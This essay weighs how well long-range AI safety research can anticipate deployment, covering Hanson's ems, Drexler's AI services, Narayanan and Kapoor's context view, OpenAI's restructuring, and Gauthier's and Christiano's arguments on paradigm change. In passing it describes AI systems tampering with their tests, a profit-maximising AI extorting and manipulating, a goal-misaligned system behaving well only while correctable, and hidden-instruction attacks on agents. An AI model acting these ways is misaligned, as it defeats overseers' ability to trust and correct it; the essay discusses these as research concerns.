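Even if AI eventually does everything, the order in which people adopt its uses could matter a lot. Early uses affect who earns the money, which safeguards become customary and what lawmakers worry about when they write the rules. The most powerful systems may end up under military secrecy if armies are the first large customers, or under ordinary contract law if offices are. Either arrangement could be hard to undo, and a catastrophe during the early uses could prevent the later ones.

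The argument does support the narrower claim that if AI becomes general, cheap and reliable, people will probably use it for most of the intellectual work they now pay for, including AI research, except where law or strong preferences prevent it. This is useful, but it's much closer to a forecast of coverage than of weighting.

### Tasks and authority

A complete list of the tasks AI will perform would still leave out much of what a safety researcher needs, including who can overrule the system and how soon. For example, a system that orders medicines for a hospital might draft each order for a pharmacist to approve. It might place orders itself up to a spending limit, with a day for someone to cancel them. Or it might control the whole budget, so that only the hospital's board could overrule it. The task is the same in each case, but a mistake that the pharmacist would correct in seconds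 could leave the hospital without insulin if nobody notices it until the board's next meeting.

Researchers need to know what a system can do without asking permission, who can stop or change it, how quickly those people can act and whether they can repair the damage. Incentives help somewhat in predicting the first. Suppose checking an AI system's output costs £2 an item. If one item in 50 is wrong, finding each error costs £100. If one item in 5,000 is wrong, it costs £10,000, and a firm will stop checking unless the average error costs it more than that. So as systems become more reliable, firms have a reason to give them more authority, even if the few remaining errors do terrible harm to other people. Liability law can counter this by making firms pay for that harm.

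In the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, businesses using the company's programming interface already handed over the task, rather than working on it with the model, in about 77% of uses, compared with about half on the consumer app. The gap exists partly because businesses use the interface to build automated software, so it doesn't show how much they trust the model.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay includes a story in which companies give AI systems more authority in stages. They begin with customer service, then give the systems open-ended instructions such as designing a car that outsells its rivals, and eventually let them manage corporate finances and fleets of drones. At each stage, training has made the visible problems rarer, so giving the systems more authority looks reasonable. Karnofsky presents the story as an illustration and says its details are very unlikely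 to match the future. The pressure to delegate seems more predictable than the particular tasks, though we can't infer from it who will be able to take the authority back.

### How much theory can add: *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has also argued for leaving most AI safety work until later, has tried to infer much more than this. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies standard social science to one technology, the brain emulation, or "em". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems will arrive within about a century, before any other kind of AI that can replace human workers wholesale.

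An employer who needs a thousand programmers can find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, someone has a reason to make another, so wages fall until they barely cover the hardware. Because employers want the best workers, most ems (emulated human minds) are copies of about a thousand people. They typically run at around a thousand times human speed, the economy doubles every month or so, and the era lasts only a year or two of ordinary time.

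Hanson defends the method in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Horgan. If nobody knows which disruptive technologies will appear, he says, researchers can define many scenarios and apply theory to each. He thinks the future is important enough for a hundred books, so any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves a book. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he compares himself to a historian, who also uses theory to fill the gaps between documents. Someone studying the future has fewer fixed points and must rely more on theory.

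Hanson doesn't claim much certainty. He expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% whether they hold or not, according to estimates quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). Alexander admires the book but finds its level of detail strange, including two pages on how ems might swear. He also doubts Hanson's evidence that such forecasts can succeed, which includes Kahn and Wiener's list. Most of the forecasts Hanson cites were simple estimates 10 to 30 years ahead, not descriptions of a whole society. The closest comparison is a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Alexander judges 8 of its 28 predictions at least somewhat correct.

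Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander thinks Hanson makes a similar mistake by assuming that competition will lead people to the best institutions. For example, Hanson's ems may make decisions with prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades with mixed success.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects that everything depends on whom employers copy, which no standard theory determines. If they copied the most docile people and treated them as slaves, he wrote in Econlib (2016), at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. The Washington Monthly review of *The Age of Em* also criticizes the book for not resolving whether ems are free agents or slaves, a question of law and power that the technology doesn't settle. In Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan adds that something as ordinary as zoning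 could prevent an economy from doubling every month. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate.

Alexander also doubted that ems would come before other AI, and developments in the ten years since support his view. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander accepts nearly everything in the book about what would happen if cheap ems did come next. That is a fair defence of a conditional forecast, but it doesn't help someone decide which condition to prepare for.

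The parts of Hanson's analysis that apply best to other kinds of AI are the least detailed. For example, any software worker is cheap to copy, so its price should fall towards the cost of running it unless an owner can restrict the copies. Hanson could describe the rest in more detail because ems have human minds, and social scientists know a fair amount about how people behave. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the AI systems of 2050.

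### One agent or many services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that advanced AI would resemble a worker. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that researchers usually picture superintelligence as a single agent with goals, an idea they borrowed from idealised models of human decision-making. He instead described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task.

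Drexler (2019) sets out the reasoning as a series of questions in the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks. As developers automate more of those tasks, AI improves faster, and eventually they can produce a service for any task that people want done. Together, these services are as general as an AGI would be, although nobody has had to build a single system with its own goals.

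Both pictures are consistent with the argument from generality, and they could lead to the same list of tasks. They differ in who can correct the systems. A company can replace its translation service, or cut off that service's access to the bank account, without changing its other systems. A single agent that runs the whole company would be much harder to remove, and might have its own reasons to avoid removal. With many services, however, each might work as intended while nobody understands their combined effects.

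Drexler's forecast has been half right. In 2023 he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems, whereas one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought general agents had become easier to build than he had assumed, and that developers would probably build them even though he saw no good reason to. But much of the deployment still looks like services, with companies fitting general models into narrow roles through instructions, extra training and limited access to tools.

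It is hard to infer from incentives which arrangement will dominate in 2050, because many buyers want something narrow, cheap and predictable, while others would rather have one assistant that handles everything. Baumann (2020), in *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, sympathises with much of Drexler's view, including the idea that people might keep control of high-level strategic decisions, but thinks we should be much less certain than Drexler's writing implies. That seems right, since people could keep control of those decisions but would have to choose to, and might have to give something up to do so.

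### Slow diffusion and fast adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with many AI forecasters about how quickly AI will have transformative effects. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on their joint work, Narayanan separates inventing new methods from building products, early adoption by users, and the slower adaptation of organisations, laws and norms. He expects the transformative effects to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers and users learn from each other, so research can't get far ahead of use.

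The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports each side on different points. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots within three years, but organisations have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau's survey found that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in late 2023 to about 10% in August 2025.

AI companies may be the most important exception to slow diffusion. A developer that uses its own model to write code doesn't need a regulator's approval or a new building, and its staff already understand the technology. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which is what we would expect if AI companies adopt AI fastest. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI will spread slowly through hospitals and courts but wrong about the few firms that most affect how quickly AI improves.

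The newsletter AI as Normal Technology also argues that nobody can predict the effects of AI on society from the technology alone. AI companions and the harms of excessive flattery by chatbots surprised observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. This is a reason to doubt confident lists of future uses, whichever side is right about the speed of change.

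Slow diffusion would give people more time to notice mistakes, but that helps only if they can still correct the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay with people and organisations. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says some of their policy conclusions may be right but rejects their view of AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Evidence about adoption rates can't settle that disagreement.

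Assuming a wait of twenty to thirty years means partly accepting the slower view, because transformative AI would probably arrive sooner if AI could rapidly improve itself inside a laboratory. If it arrives around 2050, offices, schools and ministries will probably have used weaker systems for decades and adapted to them. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety laws passed now to prevent an AGI catastrophe would aim at the wrong targets.

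### OpenAI and governments since 2015

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who imagine that AGI will dissolve human institutions. It seems safe to assume that firms, states and courts of some kind will exist in 2050, but OpenAI's short history suggests that we can be much less sure they will resemble the present ones.

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They encouraged its researchers to publish their work and planned to share any patents with the world. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and left the non-profit's board in control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control,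 but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Returns are no longer capped. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors and took a stake of about 26%. Microsoft took about 27%, and employees and other investors hold most of the rest.

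Someone in 2015 could have inferred part of this from incentives. If leading research was going to need billions of dollars of computing power, donations would not cover it, and investors would want a return and some influence. But that inference depended on a technical forecast of what research would cost, which few people made with confidence at the time. Incentives would not have suggested that investors' returns would be capped at 100 times their investment, or that two state attorneys general would help decide who controlled the company.

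OpenAI's legal structure would not have been enough to predict who could correct the company, either. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

Governments have changed course about as quickly. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from AI companies, then ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in December he signed another aimed at stopping states from regulating AI in their own ways. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The European Union postponed part of its 2024 AI Act in 2026. Governments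 have become owners as well as regulators and customers. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

People could reasonably expect governments to take more interest in AI as it became more powerful, but it has been much harder to predict what form that interest would take, even a year or two ahead.

### How small yearly risks add up

Institutions are a weak basis for a long forecast because the chance of an upheaval grows with the number of years the forecast covers. If an institution has a probability f of going through an upheaval in any given year, and the years are independent, the chance that it avoids one for T years is (1−f)^T. The chance of at least one upheaval is therefore 1−(1−f)^T.

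| Yearly chance of upheaval | Over 5 years | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 4% | 18% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | over 99% |

The 4% annual rate is only an illustration, and it means one upheaval every 25 years on average. A safety researcher planning for the next five years could reasonably ignore that risk. Over twenty-five years, an upheaval becomes more likely than not, which agrees with Ord's view that the world would be very different if timelines are long. OpenAI restructured twice in its first ten years, a rate of about 20% a year, though it is only one company and an unusual one.

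If the yearly chance of an upheaval is itself uncertain, the long-run chance is lower than the formula gives. For example, if an institution is equally likely to be completely stable or to face an 8% chance each year, the average is still 4%, but the chance of an upheaval over 25 years is about 44% instead of 64%. Some institutions do last for centuries, and a forecaster may not know which ones they are.

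T can also be measured in units other than calendar years. In Bet On It, Caplan uses the same arithmetic against Hanson's hope that ems would leave human property alone. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing that property, the chance per human year would be around 40%, because about a hundred generations would pass each year. If AI speeds up business and politics, a decade in the 2040s could contain many more opportunities for upheaval than a decade does now. But an upheaval doesn't always change the feature that matters to a safety researcher, since a company can change owners and keep the same engineers and safety tests.

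### From most to least inferable

The ranking below is for a horizon of twenty to thirty years, and assumes that AI does become general and powerful.

| Rank | Feature | Why it is more or less inferable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will want powerful AI for profit, security and influence, and some will misuse it | The motives are much older than AI and don't depend on how anyone builds it. |
| 2 | AI will spread across most existing paid intellectual work, including AI research | This follows if AI becomes cheap and reliable as well as general. Law and habit will cause exceptions and delays. |
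| 3 | Firms will feel pressure to check less and delegate more | Each error costs more to find as errors become rarer. Liability and public disasters push the other way. |
| 4 | Governments will be closely involved with the most powerful systems | The stakes make this likely, but they could act as regulators, customers or owners. |
| 5 | Whether people will mostly use single agents or many limited services | It depends on the technical paradigm, and buyers have reasons to want both. |
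| 6 | Who will own the leading systems, and who will be able to correct them | Particular institutions often change within 25 years, and formal powers can fail when someone uses them. |
| 7 | Which uses will matter most, including uses nobody has thought of | It depends on rival products, other inventions and new habits. |

The order in the middle is a matter of judgement. Someone convinced by Narayanan and Kapoor might expect organisations to keep people in control, and so rank the pressure to delegate lower. Someone who expects a government to take over the leading AI projects might rank ownership higher. It is harder to justify ranking the ability to correct AI systems near the top. Given their incentives, many people will probably want to hand over authority, but whether anyone can take it back depends on laws, organisations and technical designs that may not exist yet.

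## How far safety work depends on where a system is deployed

Nobody can say which uses of AI will matter most in 2050, or who will be able to correct the systems. How much this matters to a safety researcher depends on what the research assumes. A result can lose its value because the technical paradigm (the methods people use to build AI systems at a given time) changes, or because the deployment context changes while the methods stay the same.

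A hospital rule that a doctor must approve every prescription an AI writes would still apply if the technology changed completely, since it covers any software that writes prescriptions. But it would protect nobody if patients started getting their prescriptions from an app with no doctor involved. By contrast, a tool for reading the internal workings of a transformer is as effective on a bank's model as on a hospital's, but may be useless on a system with a different design.

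Transfer is the share of a result's value that remains when the deployment context changes. Safety work is context-specific if its value depends on one deployment context coming about, and context-general if researchers mean it to stay valuable across many. Most work falls in between. How much the work depends on the AI paradigm is a separate question.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

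Some researchers think that hardly any safety work is independent of context. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningless without a specified context.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model never sees, so a developer can stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing ordinary emails too, including marketing. Disinformation raises the same difficulty. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise news stories accurately for someone who then presents them misleadingly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found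 that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument is weaker for accidents, bias and systems that game their training. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also listed intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented.

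The argument depends on how little information the model has. In 2024 most people typed a request to a language model and read the reply, so the model had only the information they chose to give it. An AI agent that writes a fraudulent email, builds the web page behind the link and sends the message to a thousand strangers has information about most of the fraud. Fraudsters could still divide the job among several systems so that none has the full picture, so the argument still has some force, but it depends partly on how people were deploying AI in 2024.

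Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, applies a similar idea to machines of every kind. In *Safety III* (2020), she calls safety "a system property, not a component property". A car's brakes may work well at low speed and still fail to prevent a crash at 100 miles per hour on a wet road. An engineer can measure the brakes' reliability on their own, but can't tell whether the car is safe without knowing the speed and the road.

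Accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. At a chemical plant in England, programmers had told a computer to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving the controls as they were. One day, a catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the flow low, and the reactor overheated. Better components would not have prevented this, because none had failed.

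*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's approach to system safety to AI, and treats the institutions around a system as part of what has to be safe. If this holds for every kind of failure, long-range safety work will be very difficult, because researchers would need to know the context in which AI will be deployed in 2050.

### Failures that travel with the model

Some failures seem to occur wherever a model is deployed. Suppose a developer trains a coding system by rewarding it whenever its programs pass a set of tests, and it learns to tamper with the tests. The developer wanted working programs but got a system that pursues passing marks. It will do this at a bank as readily as at a hospital, and an email scanner will not prevent it.

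In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a larger version of this, in which an AI trained to maximise profit runs an organisation. The organisation might sell cheaper goods, but it might also extort rivals and manipulate governments. He thought developers had no ready way to train such a system to pursue what shareholders really wanted rather than an easily calculated number.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model, while others belong in the system around it or in the place where it is deployed. He thinks blanket statements that exclude either kind are unhelpful. This is hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions allow for some of it, but it doesn't settle which failures should be addressed in the model and which outside it.

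The history of two radiation therapy machines suggests that the harm from a software error depends on the machine it controls. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The older Therac-20 had some of the same errors, but they hurt nobody because separate hardware locks prevented an overdose.

Excessive flattery by chatbots is similar. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The tendency came from the model and appeared in all sorts of conversations. It hardly mattered to someone who wanted a birthday poem, but it could matter a great deal to someone with delusions. Researchers can therefore study a model's tendencies and try to correct them without knowing how people will use it, but they need to know the use to estimate the harm.

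Distinguishing a tendency from the harm it might cause helps least when a very capable system has goals its developers didn't intend. Given enough freedom to act, such a system might behave well in every setting where people could correct it, then try to get into one where they couldn't. Knowing where it was first deployed would be much less help in predicting the harm it might do. The case for treating safety as a property of the model is strongest here, though people disagree about how likely such systems are.

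Where an AI system is deployed affects whether anyone can keep it within safe limits. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 talk named after Leveson's book, applies her ideas to the loss of control over AI. Whoever or whatever keeps a system within safe limits must be able to observe it, understand what it is doing, decide on a response and act. A laboratory can't establish whether a ministry in 2050 will be able to do all four.

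Shutting a system down may also be safe in some settings and dangerous in others. Leveson points out that nuclear engineers rely on returning a reactor to a "safe state", which usually doesn't exist in aviation, since a plane can't stop in mid-air. An AI system that always stops when told to would be valuable in nearly any office, but if it were balancing supply and demand on a national power grid, stopping could itself cause a disaster. The value of research on making AI systems accept shutdown therefore depends on someone having arranged a safe way to stop, even though the research looks as if it applies in any setting.

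Researchers can partly get around the problem of context by testing many systems built on the same model. According to *AI as systems not just models*, the scores that developers publish for a model roughly describe the best system anyone has built on it for the test. If *S(m)* is the set of all systems that use model *m*, and *φ(s)* is the score of one of them, then

φ_reported(m) ≈ max φ(s), over all s in S(m).

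Safety researchers often look for the system with the most dangerous behaviour. If a thorough search finds no way to make a model help with a biological weapon, that result should hold in hospitals, banks and anywhere else. But researchers can only search among systems they know how to build. The most dangerous behaviour they find is therefore a lower bound on what is possible, and somebody may later exceed it with a tool that didn't exist at the time of the test. This may be a small problem over a few months, but over twenty-five years most of the relevant systems would be missing from the search.

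### Six kinds of safety work

The six examples below differ greatly in what they assume. The ratings are judgements, and someone could reasonably move most of them by one step.

| Safety work | Dependence on deployment context | Dependence on technical paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| A safety case for driverless cars | Very high. It covers particular roads, speeds and weather. | Medium. Most hazards would remain, but the evidence about the software would not. |
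| Rules for a medical assistant | High. They assume certain roles for doctors, patients and insurers. | Low. They restrict what the assistant does, however it works. |
| Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests | Fairly high. Someone has to make a request that the model can recognise as harmful. | Fairly high. The training methods suit today's language models. |
| Interpretability | Low. The same tool works on a model in any industry. | High for the tools, lower for the ideas behind them. |
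| Supervising systems that outperform their supervisors | Fairly low. Many fields will need it, but somebody must have the authority to supervise. | Medium. Most methods assume that systems learn from feedback. |
| Incident reporting | Fairly low. Operators must notice incidents and have a reason to report them. | Low. People can report a failure without knowing how the system works. |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025), safety engineering usually starts by defining the "operational design domain", the range of conditions the system will work in. Engineers then divide this range into scenarios and analyse the hazards in each. A company's safety case for driverless taxis in Phoenix would therefore provide very little evidence that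 they are safe in Oslo in January. If the company switched to a different kind of AI, a child running into the road would still be a hazard, but the company would have to repeat its tests.

Safety work on AI medical assistants varies in how much it depends on where they are deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on flawed medical advice from their argument, and think it makes sense to study the model itself for such harms. Researchers can measure how often the model gives wrong answers without knowing who will ask the questions. Rules about who may act on those answers depend much more on context. For instance, a requirement that the assistant advise only qualified doctors assumes that doctors still make the decisions.

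The chatbot's refusals depend on both scales because the method suits a product that answers requests from a person. If most requests in 2050 come from other AI systems that have already split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, a model that judges each request separately will miss most of those pieces. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on how its members reduce risk covers controls in the system around a model as well as in the model itself. Some controls in the surrounding system, such as monitoring users over time, might catch what a refusal misses. Refusing to produce sexual images of children should keep its value anywhere, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give.

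Interpretability is the study of what a model is computing, based on its internal activity. Chris Olah and his colleagues worked on image-recognition networks before they studied transformers. They carried over the idea of looking for small groups of connected units that perform a recognisable function, but still had to develop new tools. The deployment context also has some effect. If an agent keeps its notes in outside files, tools for reading the model's internals can't reach some of the information it relies on.

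*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* sets out a more pessimistic view, in which a system's internal workings change dramatically once it becomes generally intelligent. Earlier interpretability work would then fail even if developers had kept the same methods and customers. This view treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. The gradual and uneven progress of recent years doesn't fit that very well, but a sharp change could still come later.

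One way to supervise an AI that outperforms its supervisors is to have another AI look for mistakes in its work and let a person judge any dispute between them. People will probably want something like this wherever AI does work they can't check themselves, so this method depends less on context than a safety case does. But a supervisor who finds a serious mistake also needs the power to reject the work.

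Incident reporting does best on the two scales combined. Leveson calls aviation's programmes for reporting near misses "enormously successful" at giving engineers information before an accident happens. The programmes have remained useful as computers took over more of the controls, since a pilot can report that two planes came too close without understanding the software in either. But reporting can only help if people survive earlier failures that warn of worse ones. The US military used to correct flaws in its aircraft after each crash, and found this approach unacceptable for nuclear weapons. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the missiles entering service.

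Among the other five, the work that depends least on context tends to depend more on the paradigm. Researchers often avoid predicting how a system will be used by studying the machine itself more closely, which ties their results to that kind of machine. Rule-makers do the reverse. For example, the first draft of the EU's AI Act sorted systems by use.

### Gauthier's paradigmatic gap

In 2018 Jon Gauthier, then a doctoral student at MIT, came back from a workshop on AI safety doubting how long the field's results would last. His doubts were mainly about research on systems somewhat more powerful than those of the day, such as work on how to supervise a system that learns from rewards, or how to stop it from causing damage as a side effect.

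Gauthier argues that much of this work is valuable only if its solutions will still be relevant when far more dangerous systems arrive. Researchers develop those solutions within a technological paradigm that, he says, may change substantially before then. If it does, the problem may disappear or need a different solution. He concludes that people should consider how strong the current paradigm is when they bet on present safety work. He calls this danger a "paradigmatic gap" to distinguish it from the familiar worry that researchers will run out of time.

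He used "paradigm" to cover both how engineers build AI systems and how companies and customers use them. This makes the premise about change easier to accept, because either kind of change would satisfy it. But it also hides the difference between a new architecture, which could break interpretability tools, and a new market, which may not affect them.

Gauthier used horses as an analogy. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 of them to move people and freight. Their manure dried into dust that polluted the air, washed down the streets when it rained, and attracted flies that helped spread typhoid. The average city horse survived less than three years of work, and people often left the carcasses in the street. City planners could limit the number of horses, which would have held back the city's growth, or find better ways to remove the waste, which Gauthier says he would have chosen.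 Electric trolleys and then motor vehicles eventually replaced the horses and ended the problem. Cars brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which he thinks nobody in the age of horses could have foreseen.

Collisions were a problem with both horses and cars, but Gauthier says the solutions for horses looked nothing like airbags and stop lights. He is right about airbags but wrong about stop lights. London installed a gas-lit traffic signal outside Parliament in 1868, before motor cars were on sale. It exploded within weeks, but cities later used traffic signals for cars. New York adopted traffic rules in 1903, when most of its vehicles were still horse-drawn. Traffic rules govern how vehicles share a street, which depends little on what pulls them. People in 1900 could have helped make the streets of 2000 safer, such as by working on traffic rules, though probably not by designing better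 manure carts. Those carts did help the people who had to live with the manure, and present safety work can also be worth doing because it helps people now.

Several readers of a draft suggested that safety research might still apply after a change of paradigm. Gauthier agreed about the most philosophical research but wasn't convinced about the rest. Two other readers thought safety research might itself cause the change. He considered this possible for some work, such as making systems robust to deliberate attacks in the real world, but thought people could just as well call that work better machine learning. The label matters less than he suggests, because if researchers invent the new method while working on safety, the change of paradigm will hardly have made their work obsolete.

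### Christiano's case for present methods

Christiano argued in 2016 for working on the assumption that advanced AI will resemble present systems. He defined "prosaic AGI" as AI that can replicate human behaviour and is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that people would build it, high enough to make it the largest focus of research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want).

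Christiano thought researchers could start work on alignment immediately, because the existing proposals depended only weakly on details that were still unknown, such as a model's exact architecture. He also expected some of this work to transfer if advanced AI turned out to be a different kind than he had assumed, because he thought it would use many of the same techniques.

He put a limit on how much a researcher loses by not knowing which design people will eventually build. If the most likely design has probability *p* of being built, a researcher who bets on it will be right with probability *p*, and knowing the answer beforehand would raise that to 1. That knowledge therefore can't make the research more than 1/*p* times as productive on average. For example, if the most likely design has a 25% chance, knowing the answer would make the research at most four times as productive.

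Christiano's argument is good for architectures because, as he says, there are relatively few large-scale choices to make, but it is much less reassuring for deployment. The five assumptions about the scan reader in the first section had about a 17% chance of all holding, which would limit the loss to a factor of about six. A full description of how people will use, sell and regulate AI in 2050 would need many more assumptions. If the most likely description had a 1% chance, the limit would be a factor of 100. The argument therefore supports studying the machines we have, but gives hardly any support to preparing for one particular market.

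Another of his reasons doesn't apply if advanced AI is twenty to thirty years away. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if advanced AI arrived within fifteen years, and he thought prosaic AGI was much more likely in that case. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2050 should also give more weight to the possibility that AI methods will change before then.

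### Gauthier's list after eight years

Gauthier named nine assumptions central to machine learning in 2018 and thought most were likely to be obsolete within decades. He admitted that any such list was bound to look silly in hindsight. The list has held up well enough to check, although the verdicts are rough.

| Assumption in 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards | Mostly holds. Models rarely learn permanently from their users, though many can keep notes. |
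| Systems learn by reinforcement, from rewards for what they do | Holds. Developers of language models rely on it much more than they did in 2018. |
| The data come from a source that doesn't change | Partly holds. It remains a common simplification in training. |
| Agents choose from a list of separate actions | Holds on paper. A language model picks one piece of text at a time from a fixed list, but can combine them without limit. |
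| The designer specifies what each action will do | Largely gone for agents that write and run their own programs. |
| Systems learn through many small adjustments that reduce their errors | Holds. |
| A model has a fixed set of adjustable numbers | Holds, though many systems also search through documents. |
| Systems work on separate tasks or objectives | Much weaker. One model does thousands of tasks, but developers still train it on defined objectives. |
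| Probability theory is the framework for learning and inference | Partly holds. Language models predict probabilities, but few developers build them around formal probabilistic reasoning. |

Four of the nine assumptions clearly hold, three hold in part or on paper, and two have weakened a lot. This is roughly what someone who shared Gauthier's view should have predicted for the first eight years. If each assumption had an even chance of lasting 25 years and the same risk of failing every year, it would have a 0.5^(8/25), or about 80%, chance of lasting eight years, so we would expect about two of the nine to have failed by now. Because Gauthier was forecasting over decades, the record so far is only a partial test of his view.

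The list also makes the methods look more stable than they were, because its category of learning through small adjustments covers nearly everything developers have tried since 2018, including the switch to transformers for language and training one enormous model on much of the internet. Those changes would have mattered to an interpretability researcher whose tools fitted an older design.

Even so, uses seem to have changed more than methods. The two assumptions that weakened most, about what a system can affect and how many jobs it does, are the ones closest to deployment. In 2018 there were no general assistants like ChatGPT, and now they are in everyday use. The comparison can't be exact because Gauthier's list is nearly all about methods, and nobody drew up an equally careful list of uses. The new uses also became possible only because the methods improved.

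Safety research from that time gives more direct evidence about transfer. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, named interpretability and adversarial examples as problems that mattered both immediately and in the longer term. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a system fail, and in 2018 they were mostly slightly altered images. Today's attackers more often hide instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. Krakovna was right that the problem would last, but a defence that cleans up altered images can't detect a hidden instruction. Researchers also used simple grid worlds to test for side effects and reward gaming. People still worry about both problems, but few would now test a leading model by having it move around a grid.

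Learning from human preferences did better. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Gauthier thought work on specifying rewards in this way mattered only if many of the assumptions on his list held, and most of them did. OpenAI later used the same basic method to turn its language models into ChatGPT, so the work proved useful without the researchers having to foresee chatbots.

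This success is easy to remember, but nobody has counted the safety papers from 2018 that led nowhere. The method also spread because it made better products, which doesn't show that it kept its value for safety. It relies on people to tell good behaviour from bad, and that will be hardest with the systems that worried Christiano and Gauthier.

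## Whether ignorance of deployment is a reason to wait

Since nobody can say how people will use AI in 2050, it might seem sensible to put off most safety work until somebody can. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can foresee how people will deploy advanced AI twenty to thirty years ahead.
2. Safety work is useful only if it fits that deployment.
3. The missing knowledge will arrive while there is still time to act on it.
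4. People can save the money and effort they don't spend now and use them later.
5. So most safety work should wait.

The record of long-range forecasts largely supports the claim that nobody can foresee deployment, though some incentives are easier to predict than particular uses. Some safety work, such as safety cases for driverless taxis, has to fit its deployment, but this is much less true of incident reporting. Most of the disagreement is about whether people will learn enough about deployment in time and whether they can save their effort for later.

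### Ord's and Hanson's cases for delay

Toby Ord gave a careful version of the argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He describes someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the most serious risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for not knowing this, but she would have relied less on luck if she had worked later. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. The further away a risk is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would reduce it.

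Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among respondents from the top 100 AI researchers, the median date was 2050. That put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away, and he thought specific research in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He gives four main reasons why early research loses value. It may address the wrong risk, it may address the right risk in the wrong way, somebody else may do it anyway, and later tools may make it easier. Moderate losses from each can combine to bring the value below a tenth. If each independently leaves 55% of the value, about 9% (0.55⁴) remains.

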